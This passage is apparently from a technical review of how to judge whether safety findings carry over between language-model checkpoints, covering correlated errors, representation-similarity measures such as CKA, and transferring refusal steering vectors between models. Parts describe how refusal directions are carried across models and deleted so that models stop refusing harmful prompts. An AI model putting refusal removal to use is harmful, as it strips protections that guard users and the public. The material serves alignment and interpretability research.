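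Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. It needs the reliability of each model's measured rates, meaning how well they would correlate with a fresh set of rates from the same model. If r is the observed correlation and R_A and R_B are the reliabilities, then

corrected correlation = r / √(R_A × R_B)

With an observed correlation of 0.75 and reliabilities of 0.9, the corrected correlation is 0.75 / 0.9, or 0.83. The models' underlying rates are therefore more closely correlated than the observed rates, but the remaining difference is too large for sampling error to explain.

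A single run of the test is enough to measure reliability. To correct the correlations between their models, Chang and colleagues split each model's 20 responses per prompt into odd- and even-numbered halves, calculated a rate from each half, and correlated the two sets of rates. Each half has only ten responses, so this correlation underestimates the reliability of all 20. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for this. If the halves correlate at h, the full set has a reliability of 2h / (1 + h), so a correlation of 0.82 becomes a reliability of 0.90.

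The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. If both reliabilities are 0.4, an observed correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.75, and a small error in any of these inputs would change the result a lot. The corrected value can even exceed 1. Collecting more responses is better than relying on a large correction. The correction also doesn't remove a consistent mistake by the judge, because the judge makes it in both halves of the data and the rates still look reliable.

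Noise also biases comparisons when researchers take the prompts that break one model most often and try them on another. Some of these prompts rank high only by chance, so the first model's measured failure rate on them is too high and the second model looks safer by comparison. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues chose the top tenth of prompts using half of the first model's responses and calculated its failure rate on them from the other half.

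### What predicts shared errors

Several studies have measured how often models make the same mistakes, and what the models that do so have in common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

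When both models in a pair answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Part of each gap arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and models with nothing in common except a reasonable grasp of the subject could choose the same ones.

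The researchers then used regression to test which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. It was also higher for models of similar size. On Helm, agreement was only 2.2 points higher for two models from the same company, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more than an average pair. The most accurate models therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies.

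In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the models' deviations from human ratings. They report that, across the three datasets, the features they included explain from 34% of the variation (Hugging Face, the only dataset with information on architecture and size) to 62% (Helm). Even the features that people most often cite when they call two models similar therefore leave much of the variation unexplained.

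Architecture is also a poor guide to shared training in these data. Many fine-tunes of Meta's Llama models carry the Llama architecture label, but so do the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 3 models, which do not descend from Llama. Some models may be closely related without any label showing it. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

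Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even after CAPA adjusts for the extra agreement that high accuracy produces by chance. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. A high CAPA score between two capable checkpoints may therefore reflect their capability as much as their common ancestry.

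Instead of relying on labels such as company and architecture, Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then used a compression program to measure how much one model's text helps to shorten another's. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

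(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two texts compress to 600 bytes each and to 900 bytes together, the distance is (900 − 600)/600, or 0.5. It would be 1 if the texts had no patterns in common and about 0 if they were identical.

The compression distance between two texts can also be small merely because they use the same characters in similar proportions. The researchers therefore shuffled the bytes of every response, recalculated the distances, and kept only the part of each original distance that the distances between shuffled responses did not predict. After this correction, models whose texts were further apart shared fewer failures, whereas they had shared slightly more under the original distances.

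To measure shared failure, they had the models answer questions from ten benchmarks five times each. For each pair of models, they looked at every pairing of their answers to the same question where at least one was wrong, and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. They estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers. Unlike Kim and colleagues' random baseline, this accounts for some wrong answers being more popular than others. The measure leaves out cases where both models are right, which CAPA includes, but the two measures ranked pairs of models in a broadly similar order on the benchmarks where both could be calculated.

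The main result is that model pairs with higher compression-based diversity tended to rank lower on shared failure, after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the intervals for individual benchmarks excluded zero in only four cases.

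Similarity of meaning alone predicted little about shared failure. With only accuracy held fixed, the correlation between semantic distance and shared failure was −0.019, and its interval included zero. With the same control, the correlation for compression was −0.148, which is a fairer figure to compare with −0.019 than −0.216 is. Models can evidently express similar ideas in open-ended writing without failing on the same questions.

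The association is weak, however. The measure accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank left after the adjustments (−0.216 squared is about 0.05). The correlation also depends on how the researchers adjust for accuracy. In one check, it was −0.026 with a linear adjustment on the original scale, −0.110 with a quadratic one and −0.143 with ranks. Tieman and Markou argue that ranks suit the data best, but a result this sensitive to the adjustment needs repeating on other models before anyone uses it to choose which checkpoints to test.

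### From shared errors to shared effects

These studies predict whether two models make the same errors, but not whether they respond in the same way to an intervention. The leaderboard and compression studies measured each model without applying a safety intervention, so they have no intervention effects to compare. They also used mostly questions with a single correct answer rather than harmful requests, and few of the model pairs they compared were as closely related as two checkpoints from one training run.

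One experiment by Goel and colleagues comes closer, because it measures the effect of training. They fine-tuned strong models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers written by weaker models of 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairings on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar each strong model's answers were to those of its weak teacher. The strong models gained more when the two were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy between teacher and student, and after adjusting for them it was −0.35.

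Behavioural similarity can therefore help predict how much a model gains from training. But this experiment compared students with their teachers, and a student has more to learn from a teacher that makes different mistakes. Carrying over a safety result requires comparing two students given the same training, and the correlation doesn't show whether two similar students gain equally.

Refusal rates from repeated sampling may be more useful than single labels for comparing checkpoints, because they give some indication of which prompts a model is close to refusing. But they can't distinguish between two models that both comply 20 times out of 20.

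## Measuring whether two checkpoints represent inputs alike

Two checkpoints that both grant a request 20 times out of 20 may still process it quite differently, and a researcher who has their weights can look for the difference in their activations. The activations can't be compared number by number, because the two models' coordinates differ and their layers may differ in size. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), the most common measure, instead compares how each model arranges a set of prompts relative to one another.

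### Calculating CKA

The calculation has four steps:

1. Give both models the same n prompts.
2. For each prompt, record the activations at one chosen layer and one chosen token. Put model A's in a matrix X, with a row for each prompt and a column for each unit, and model B's in a matrix Y.
3. Centre both matrices by subtracting from each column its average over the prompts, so that only the differences between prompts remain.
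4. Calculate

CKA = ||Y'X||_F² / (||X'X||_F ||Y'Y||_F)

Y' is Y with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry of Y'X multiplies the activation of one unit in B by the activation of one unit in A for each prompt, then adds up the products. The entry is far from zero when the two activations rise and fall together, or when one rises as the other falls. ||·||_F² is the sum of the squares of all entries, and ||·||_F is its square root. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

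CKA is easier to interpret in an equivalent form, as the cosine similarity between two tables, XX' and YY', with each table treated as one long list of numbers. XX' has a row and a column for every prompt, and each entry measures how similarly model A represents two prompts. YY' does the same for model B. Both tables are n by n, so the models don't need to have the same width.

Rotating all of a model's activations, multiplying them all by the same number, or renumbering the units leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes CKA, even when the next layer reverses the stretching and the model's output stays the same.

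### How a small feature disappears from the score

Suppose eight prompts cover every combination of English or French, harmful or harmless, and polite or blunt. Let a be a column of eight numbers, +1/√8 for the English prompts and −1/√8 for the French ones. Let b separate harmful from harmless in the same way, and c polite from blunt. Each column averages zero and has length 1, and the three are orthogonal, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the others. Two models with two units each now produce

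X = [10a, b] and Y = [10a, c].

Both models respond strongly to language. Model A also responds weakly to harmfulness, and model B to politeness. The only non-zero entry in Y'X is 100, from the two language units, so the numerator of CKA is 100², or 10,000. X'X and Y'Y each have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has a Frobenius norm of √10,001. CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999.

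But model B has no information about harmfulness at this layer. A researcher building a refusal direction from these eight prompts would get a usable direction in A and zero in B. If b encodes refusal, the near-perfect score gives no evidence about whether the models share it.

This happens because a feature's size enters the formula to the fourth power. The language feature here is ten times as large as the harmfulness feature, so it counts 10,000 times as much. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, identify this weighting as the cause of CKA's insensitivity. A feature's size in the activations is also a poor guide to its importance, because later layers can amplify a small feature.

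### Other ways to compare activations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of A's units and the weighted sum of B's units that correlate most strongly across the prompts. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and researchers often average the correlations. Procrustes distance rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the squared difference that remains. Nearest-neighbour overlap counts how many of each prompt's k closest prompts are the same in both models. A learned linear map predicts B's activations from A's by regression, and researchers should test it on prompts they didn't use to fit it.

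These measures give very different results on the eight prompts:

| Measure | Changes that don't affect it | Result for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes distance, after scaling both matrices to size 1 | Rotation, uniform scaling | 0.02, where 0 is identical and 2 is the maximum |
| Average canonical correlation | Any reversible linear change | 0.5 |
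| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Any change that keeps the same prompts closest | 0% for k = 1, 100% for k = 3 |
| Linear map from A to B | Any reversible linear change to A | Explains 99% of B's variation, but none of c |

CCA detects the mismatch because it gives small features the same weight as large ones, but this means it also gives full weight to directions that contain only noise. It also fails when a model has more units than there are prompts, because it can then make the weighted sums match perfectly whatever the data.

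The overlap between two models' nearest neighbours depends on k, the number of neighbours counted for each prompt. In model A, each prompt's nearest neighbour is the one that differs only in politeness. In model B, it is the one that differs only in harmfulness, so the overlap is zero at k = 1. At k = 3, the overlap is complete, because each prompt's neighbours in both models are the other three prompts in the same language.

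Fitting a linear map is the similarity measure closest to transferring a steering vector, since methods such as PRISM use a linear map to translate the vector. But a map that explains 99% of the variation can still lose the feature that matters, as it does here. Linear maps can also fit well between networks that work in different ways. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested whether CKA and linear maps could identify a vision network's architecture when the correct one was among the candidates. CKA always scored the correct architecture highest, although some wrong ones came close. Linear maps sometimes scored a wrong one highest. For example, some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback connections, matched best with CORnet-S, which has them.

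### Choices that change the score

The choice of prompts affects the result most. If the researcher in the example used only the four English prompts, language would no longer vary, so centring would remove it. CKA would then fall from 0.9999 to 0, although neither model had changed. Han and colleagues also found that the type of image affected how well the measures could distinguish the correct architecture from the others.

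Adding more prompts doesn't fix a poor selection. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) explain in *Contravariance Theory* that the score from a biased set of inputs converges on the score for a different task. To compare checkpoints for refusal, it therefore makes sense to use harmful and harmless requests that match in language, length and format, so that harmfulness accounts for more of the remaining variation.

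For two checkpoints with the same architecture, the natural choice is to compare layers with the same number, especially the layer where the intervention acts. The choice of layer can change the result greatly, so a single CKA value for a pair of models means little unless the researcher also reports the layer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared models from eight families and found an average CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, where a model first turns tokens into numbers, and 0.944 in the middle layers.

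Researchers usually compute a refusal direction from activations at the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request. Other positions are harder to match, since two models may divide the same text into different tokens. Even the last token can differ if the checkpoints use different chat formats, which could lower the similarity score for reasons unrelated to refusal. Comparing activations during the response requires giving both models the same response text.

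#### Too few prompts

CKA is biased upwards when there are few prompts relative to the number of units. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random, unrelated activations. If both models have p units, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

Suppose p is 4,096. With 256 prompts, the number Armstrong and colleagues used to build a refusal direction, two unrelated sets of random numbers would score about 0.94. They would score 0.80 with 1,000 prompts and 0.29 with 10,000. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than there are units, so the inflation is generally smaller. Even so, a score of 0.9 on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence of similarity on its own.

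The bias arises because the tables XX' and YY' also compare each prompt with itself. Those entries lie on the diagonal and are always positive, so they make the tables look alike even when nothing else does. The standard correction sets the diagonals to zero. If K and L are the tables XX' and YY' calculated without centring and with zeros on the diagonal, and 1 is a column of n ones, then calculate

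H(K,L) = [tr(KL) + (1'K1)(1'L1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1'KL1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

where tr(KL) is the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L. The other two terms do the job of centring. Debiased CKA is H(K,L) / √(H(K,K) × H(L,L)). It ranges from −1 to 1, and stays near zero for unrelated data. Murphy and colleagues checked this by comparing random matrices with 1,024 rows, one of them with between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose towards 1 as the number of columns grew, and debiased CKA did not.

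The correction can make the score too low if a researcher records only some of the units. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) simulates a case where the true CKA is 1 and the activations vary equally in 300 dimensions. With 200 units from each system, the paper's formula predicts a score of about 0.40. The paper proposes a second correction for this problem, which matters most in neuroscience, where nobody can record every neuron, but also affects anyone who saves a sample of a model's units to reduce storage.

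Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that every estimator of CKA or of squared Procrustes distance is biased. They study the squared difference between the two tables without CKA's rescaling, and this quantity does have an unbiased estimator. To estimate its error, they recommend repeatedly resampling both the prompts and the units. This becomes unreliable when the distance is close to zero, so they suggest methods such as a permutation test for that case.

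#### A baseline from shuffled pairs

Shuffling the rows of Y matches A's activations on one prompt with B's on another. Repeating this many times shows what score the two models would get if their responses to individual prompts were unrelated. Murphy and colleagues applied this control to image-recognition networks and recordings of human brain activity. For magnetoencephalography recordings, ordinary CKA was the same with or without shuffling. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled data.

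Any shared feature is enough to beat this baseline, so shuffling prompts only within groups is a stricter test. In the eight-prompt example, shuffling the English and French prompts separately would leave CKA at 0.9999 or higher, which would show that language explains the score. With real prompts, a researcher could shuffle the harmful and harmless requests separately. If the score barely falls, the models may share little beyond the difference between the two groups.

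### Testing the measures against what models do

Simon Kornblith and colleagues made the case for CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). As Murphy and colleagues recount, they compared networks that had the same architecture and training settings but different random seeds, and CKA detected a similarity between corresponding layers that several common measures missed. This counts in CKA's favour only if networks that differ only in seed really are alike. They may be alike in most respects, but the jailbreak study by Chang, Kuo and colleagues shows that they can fail on noticeably different prompts.

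Ding and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They first deleted directions from the last-layer activations of BERT, an early language model, starting with those along which the activations varied least. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed a measure's value by more than changing the pretraining seed did.

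CKA did not reach the detection threshold until 97% of the directions had been removed. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance reached the threshold with about 85% removed and accuracy at 70%, and a weighted form of CCA reached it with about 55% removed and accuracy at 75%. But the CCA measure reached it early because of a flaw. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer of one model and any other layer of the same model.

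The researchers then tested whether the measures could predict differences in performance. In each test they took the best-performing network or layer as a reference, measured how far every other one was from it, and correlated that distance with the gap in performance. The table gives rank correlations for some of their language tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking by distance gave exactly the same order as ranking by performance gap.

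| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | Weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Classifying reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed and directions deleted | Classifying reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
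| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

All three measures do well at the top of the table, where the differences are large, such as those between an early and a late layer. They do much worse in the last two rows, which are closer to the case of applying a safety result to a model from a different pretraining run. The measures had moderate success where the models shared a base model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Ding and colleagues suggest that this contrast may also arise because accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, while the differences in the later tests were smaller and so harder to predict. Every test evaluated how well the measures predicted a gap in performance, Y, rather than a gap in the effect of an intervention, D.

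CKA can also change greatly while the model's behaviour stays the same. Murphy and colleagues credit MohammadReza Davari and colleagues (2022) with showing that shifting the activations of some inputs can move CKA to almost any value without affecting the network's function. For example, if two identical models both have activations [10a, b] on the eight prompts, their CKA is 1. Giving the second model an extra unit with activations 100c, which separates polite from blunt prompts by a wide margin, lowers their CKA to 0.01. If the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero, both models still produce the same output for every prompt.

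### High similarity on problems that models get wrong

Usama and Chang tested whether language models with similar activations also reason alike. They used 16 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and 800 problems, split equally among mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For their main results, they took activations at the last token of each problem and averaged over all 91 pairs of the 14 smaller models.

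The average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 problems that at least ten solved. The overlap among the five nearest neighbours was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. The difference was clear for science and misconceptions and negligible for everyday situations. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

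The researchers suggest that hard problems spread a model's attention more evenly over the text, so different models produce similar, rather uninformative activations. Their evidence for this is correlational. If they are right, high CKA on jailbreaks that work on both checkpoints might only mean that neither detected that the request was harmful.

The absolute scores are probably too high, because the paper gives the uncorrected formula for CKA and each group contained only about 200 problems. With 3,000-dimensional activations, random data would score about 0.94 on the hard group and 0.93 on the easy one. This bias is nearly equal for the two groups, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap of 0.067 between them. It may help explain why, in the paper, untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), though shared architecture could also contribute. A CKA of 0.8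 between two trained models therefore doesn't establish that they learned the same things.

Similarity also depended on the stage of processing. For each model, the researchers found the first layer from which a probe (a simple classifier) could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The 0.274 is hard to reconcile with the 0.917 that the paper reports for deep layers in a separate comparison, so it may depend heavily on how the researchers divided the layers.

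Finally, they tested whether the information that models share affects their answers. A probe trained on one model's activations predicted with 66% accuracy whether another model would answer correctly, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probe relied on from the model's activations changed 1.5% of answers on the five problems that every model had solved and 5.5% on the 224 easy problems. Removing a single attention head, one of the components that move information between tokens, changed up to 63% of answers in one model.

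Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it much. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because the probe was barely better than guessing. It may have found directions that contained little information about correctness, in which case removing them would have little effect. The models were also much less closely related than most checkpoints that developers compare. Still, the experiment illustrates why researchers who find similar activations should intervene on them before concluding that the models work in the same way.

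### Identical functions with low CKA

Yamins and Nayebi prove that two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a CKA close to zero. Their construction starts with a layer that detects two unrelated features of equal size. Network A has M copies of the unit for the first feature and one for the second, and network B has one unit for the first and M for the second. The next layer divides its original weight for a feature equally among the copies, so their combined contribution stays the same. Both networks therefore give identical outputs, and a reversible linear map converts one network's activations into the other's. But their raw CKA is

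2M / (M² + 1)

which is 0.8 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. A low score is therefore weak evidence that two networks work differently. Trained models probably don't duplicate units so neatly, and two post-trainings of the same base model start with the same units, so such an extreme gap between closely related checkpoints seems unlikely.

A high score is more informative, because Yamins and Nayebi also prove that the closer CKA is to 1, the better a linear map must predict one model's activations from the other's. However, their general bound allows the unexplained variation to be proportional to the square root of 1 − CKA. In the first eight-prompt example, CKA was 0.0001 below 1, and the linear map missed 1% of the variation, which was the whole of c.

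The duplicated units also show that two networks with identical ordinary outputs can respond differently to the same intervention, so comparing those outputs cannot predict the difference. Suppose one network has a single refusal unit and the other has four copies, each read by the next layer with a quarter of the weight. Adding a steering vector of length 1 raises the single unit by 1. A vector of the same length spread evenly over the four copies raises each by only 0.5, so the refusal signal reaching the next layer rises half as much.

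CKA can also miss differences in how training changes a model. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that two tasks can produce identical activations, and hence a CKA of 1, while scoring zero on a measure of how similar their training updates are. An update depends on the model's errors as well as its activations, whereas CKA compares only activations. The proof compares tasks rather than checkpoints, but the same reasoning suggests that two checkpoints with matching activations could change differently during the same safety training if they make different mistakes on the training examples.

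## Whether similar representations let an intervention work in another model

Two models' activations can match closely in ways that have little influence on what either model does. Usama and Chang suspected this of the information their models shared. A more direct test is to build an intervention from one model's activations and apply it to the other. If it changes the second model's behaviour about as much as an intervention built from that model's own activations does, the two models probably handle the behaviour in corresponding ways.

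### How a steering vector is carried

Suppose someone has already built a refusal vector for a source model, A, and wants to use it in a target model, B. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give both models the same prompts, and record each model's activations at one layer, usually about equally deep in both.
2. Fit a map that predicts B's activations from A's, such as a linear map with matrix W and offset b.
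3. Multiply A's refusal vector by W. The offset drops out, because the vector is the difference between two averages and b is part of both.
4. Add the resulting vector to B's activations, or remove it from them, and measure how B's behaviour changes.

Recovery compares this change with the effect of B's own vector:

R = (E_carried − E_0) / (E_native − E_0)

E_0 is the outcome without steering, E_native is the outcome with B's own vector, and E_carried is the outcome with the carried vector. If B refuses 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 52% with its own vector and 29% with the carried vector, recovery is (29 − 2)/(52 − 2), or 54%.

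The ratio is meaningful only if B's own vector has a clear effect, since otherwise the denominator is close to zero. A high recovery can also mislead, because a large enough change to a model's activations in any direction may disrupt a behaviour. Researchers therefore repeat the test with other vectors of equal size, called specificity controls. Armstrong and colleagues used three: a random direction in B, a random direction at right angles to B's own refusal vector, and a random direction in A carried to B through the map. The last control tests whether the map turns any direction into one that makes B refuse.

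### Recovery of 2%, 54% or 102% between the same models

Armstrong and colleagues tested 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as a source for the other ten, which gives 110 ordered pairs. For refusal, they excluded Mistral-7B as a target because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts to begin with, which left 100 pairs.

They fitted the maps by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large entries in W. They then added each carried vector to the target model's activations, at the lowest strength that had worked for the target's own vector, and counted refusals on 64 harmless prompts.

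The recovery depended heavily on which prompts they had used to fit the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Mean recovery of refusal steering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 600 maths word problems | 2% | 0% to 3% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 37% to 70% |
| The ordinary questions, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% | 80% to 96% |
| The ordinary questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% | 99% to 107% |
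| The ordinary questions, plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts | 102% | 99% to 106% |

The regression received only the activations, without labels showing which prompts were harmful. Control directions recovered at most 1%, so the carried vectors did not work merely by disturbing the target model. In one example, the researchers carried a vector from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B and asked the Llama model to name three programming jobs. It answered as usual when the map was fitted on ordinary questions alone, but refused when the fit also included harmful and harmless prompts.

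Few individual runs had low recovery. With 16 prompts of each kind, 97% of the 500 runs (100 pairs, each with five random draws of prompts) recovered at least 80%, and the weakest recovered 44%. Six of the eight weakest runs had Llama-3.2-1B as their target. That model's own vector has one of the smallest effects in the study, so the same absolute shortfall lowers its recovery more.

The 102% recovery comes from a single strength per target, so it doesn't mean carried vectors are better than native ones. Over the whole range of strengths, carried vectors recovered 95% of the native effect when the map's prompts included the 512 harmful and harmless ones, and 67% when they did not. The researchers needed the target's own vector to choose the strength, so someone with only a carried vector would have to find a suitable strength by testing the target.

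Removing refusal was harder. When the researchers deleted the carried direction from the target's activations on harmful prompts, recovery was 71% with the map fitted on ordinary questions and 82% with the 512 prompts added. This method deletes the same direction at every layer, although that direction comes from a single layer. Recovery rose to 101% (interval 89% to 112%) when the researchers fitted a separate map at each layer and deleted that layer's own carried direction. They measured this last figure against native directions that also varied by layer.

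In Phi-3-mini, a better map made removal less effective. Adding harmful and harmless prompts to the data used to fit the map lowered recovery from 21–69%, depending on the source, to 4–13%. The researchers had scaled all activations to length 1 before fitting the maps. When they computed Phi-3-mini's own refusal vector from scaled activations, removing it still left the model refusing 81% of harmful prompts, compared with 13% for the vector from unscaled activations. The better map lowered recovery because it reproduced this ineffective vector more accurately.

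The researchers also transferred a direction that scores candidate answers to exam questions, and its success depended on how closely the map's prompts matched the task. A map fitted on the ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the accuracy that the target's own direction adds on ARC, a collection of science questions, even though 600 of the ordinary questions came from ARC. The direction operates on the activations for a question followed by a possible answer, but the ordinary prompts contained only questions. Adding candidate answers to the map's prompts raised recovery to 88%.

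#### What CKA would have predicted

On the ordinary questions, CKA at middle depth averaged 0.84 over 136 pairs from 17 models. The average fell to 0.01 when the researchers shuffled one model's prompts, so too few prompts does not explain the high score. But a pair's CKA on given prompts does not depend on the map later fitted between the two models, while average recovery ranged from 2% to 102% depending on the map.

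CKA was higher between models of the same family (0.87) than between models of different families (0.82), but recovery was 102% for both groups when the map's prompts included harmful and harmless ones. With ordinary questions alone, recovery was 58% within families and 53% across them, with widely overlapping intervals. Model size also made little difference. A vector from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and a vector from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model.

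CKA may still be useful for comparing pairs of models. The paper reports that a related measure, the correlation between two models' tables of distances between prompts, predicts fairly well how accurately a linear map will fit (rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.67). It does not report whether pairs with higher CKA have higher recovery.

A failed transfer is equally weak evidence that two models differ. The map from maths problems recovered almost nothing between models that another map connected almost perfectly, so its prompts caused the failure.

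### Deriving the coverage score

Regression can learn to translate a direction only from prompts whose activations vary along it. Armstrong and colleagues use this to define a coverage score that doesn't require measuring B's behaviour.

Assume that, on the prompts that matter, B's activations are a linear function of A's apart from random noise:

y = Mx + b + noise

If d is model A's refusal vector, then model B's refusal vector is Md on average, because b cancels. A perfect map, with W = M, would send d exactly to Md.

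Ridge regression does not quite find M. It chooses the W that minimises

(total squared prediction error) + λ × (sum of the squared entries of W)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To see what the penalty does, divide A's activation space into perpendicular directions v_1, v_2 and so on, along which the map's prompts vary independently of one another. Let s_i be the prompts' total squared variation along v_i. Averaged over the noise, the map translates v_i as M would, but shrinks the result by the factor

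s_i / (s_i + λ)

This is close to 1 where the prompts vary a lot, and 0 where they don't vary at all.

Now let a_i be the amount of d that lies along v_i. After shrinking, a_i × s_i / (s_i + λ) of it remains. The coverage score c is the length of what remains of d, divided by d's original length:

c = √( Σ (a_i s_i / (s_i + λ))² / Σ a_i² )

For example, suppose λ is 1 and d has length 1, with components of 0.6 along v_1 and 0.8 along v_2. Suppose also that ordinary questions vary strongly along v_1 (s_1 = 99) and hardly at all along v_2 (s_2 = 0.25). The factors are then 0.99 and 0.2, which reduce the components of d to 0.594 and 0.16, so c is 0.62. Adding harmful prompts that raise s_2 to 99 would raise c to 0.99.

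The score also limits how far the carried vector's direction can differ from that of B's own vector. Shrinking removes a part of d whose length along each v_i is a_i × λ / (s_i + λ). Since s_i² + λ² is at most (s_i + λ)², the squared lengths of the remaining and removed parts add up to at most the squared length of d. The removed part is therefore at most √(1 − c²) times as long as d.

M might stretch the removed part more than it stretches d. Let κ be the most that M stretches any direction, divided by how much it stretches d. The angle θ between the average carried vector and B's average native vector then satisfies

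sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

If M stretches every direction equally, κ is 1. In the example with c = 0.62, the limit on the angle is then 52°, and the actual angle is 38°. In the experiments, average coverage for refusal was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with all 512 harmful and harmless prompts added. When κ is 1, these coverages give limits of 28° and 6°. A larger κ weakens the guarantee, and at a coverage of 0.88 there is no guarantee once κ exceeds about 2.1.

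#### What coverage predicts

Coverage and recovery had a rank correlation of 0.67 across 3,500 refusal runs with different pairs, maps and random draws. The relationship resembles a threshold. Recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

Among pairs that all used the map from ordinary questions, however, the correlation was −0.05, so the 0.67 comes mainly from differences between maps. The score depends almost entirely on A's activations, and B affects it only through the choice of λ, so a given source gets nearly the same score for every target. But with this map, recovery depended most on the target, with averages ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B. Coverage can be used to check whether a set of prompts is adequate for building a map, but not to predict which of two untested checkpoints will respond better.

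The same limitation appeared when the researchers tested how well the maps predicted activations. Maps fitted on one domain had an R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. On the other eight domains, their R² was −1.94. Even a map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth. A map fitted on all nine scored 0.47 across them.

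Anyone who applies an intervention to another model because the two models have similar activations should measure that similarity on the inputs the intervention is meant to affect. Two models with a high similarity score on general questions may still differ on the harmful requests that a refusal vector has to handle.

### Choosing a source by patching

Armstrong and colleagues also tried a measure that depends on both models in a pair. They ran A on an ordinary prompt, mapped its activations into B's coordinates, and substituted the result for B's own activations at the last token. They then compared B's probabilities for the next token with and without this substitution, or patch. If p is the original probability of a token and q its probability after patching, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

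KL = Σ p log(p / q)

with the sum taken over all possible next tokens. It is zero if the patch changes nothing, so a low value means that B can continue from the mapped activations almost as well as from its own.

With the map from ordinary questions, pairs with lower divergence tended to have higher recovery of refusal, but the rank correlation was only −0.35, with an interval from −0.72 to 0.05. The correlation was weak partly because any patch disturbs some targets more than others, which makes divergences hard to compare across targets. When the researchers subtracted each target's average from both measures, the correlation was −0.46, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance (permutation test, p < 0.001).

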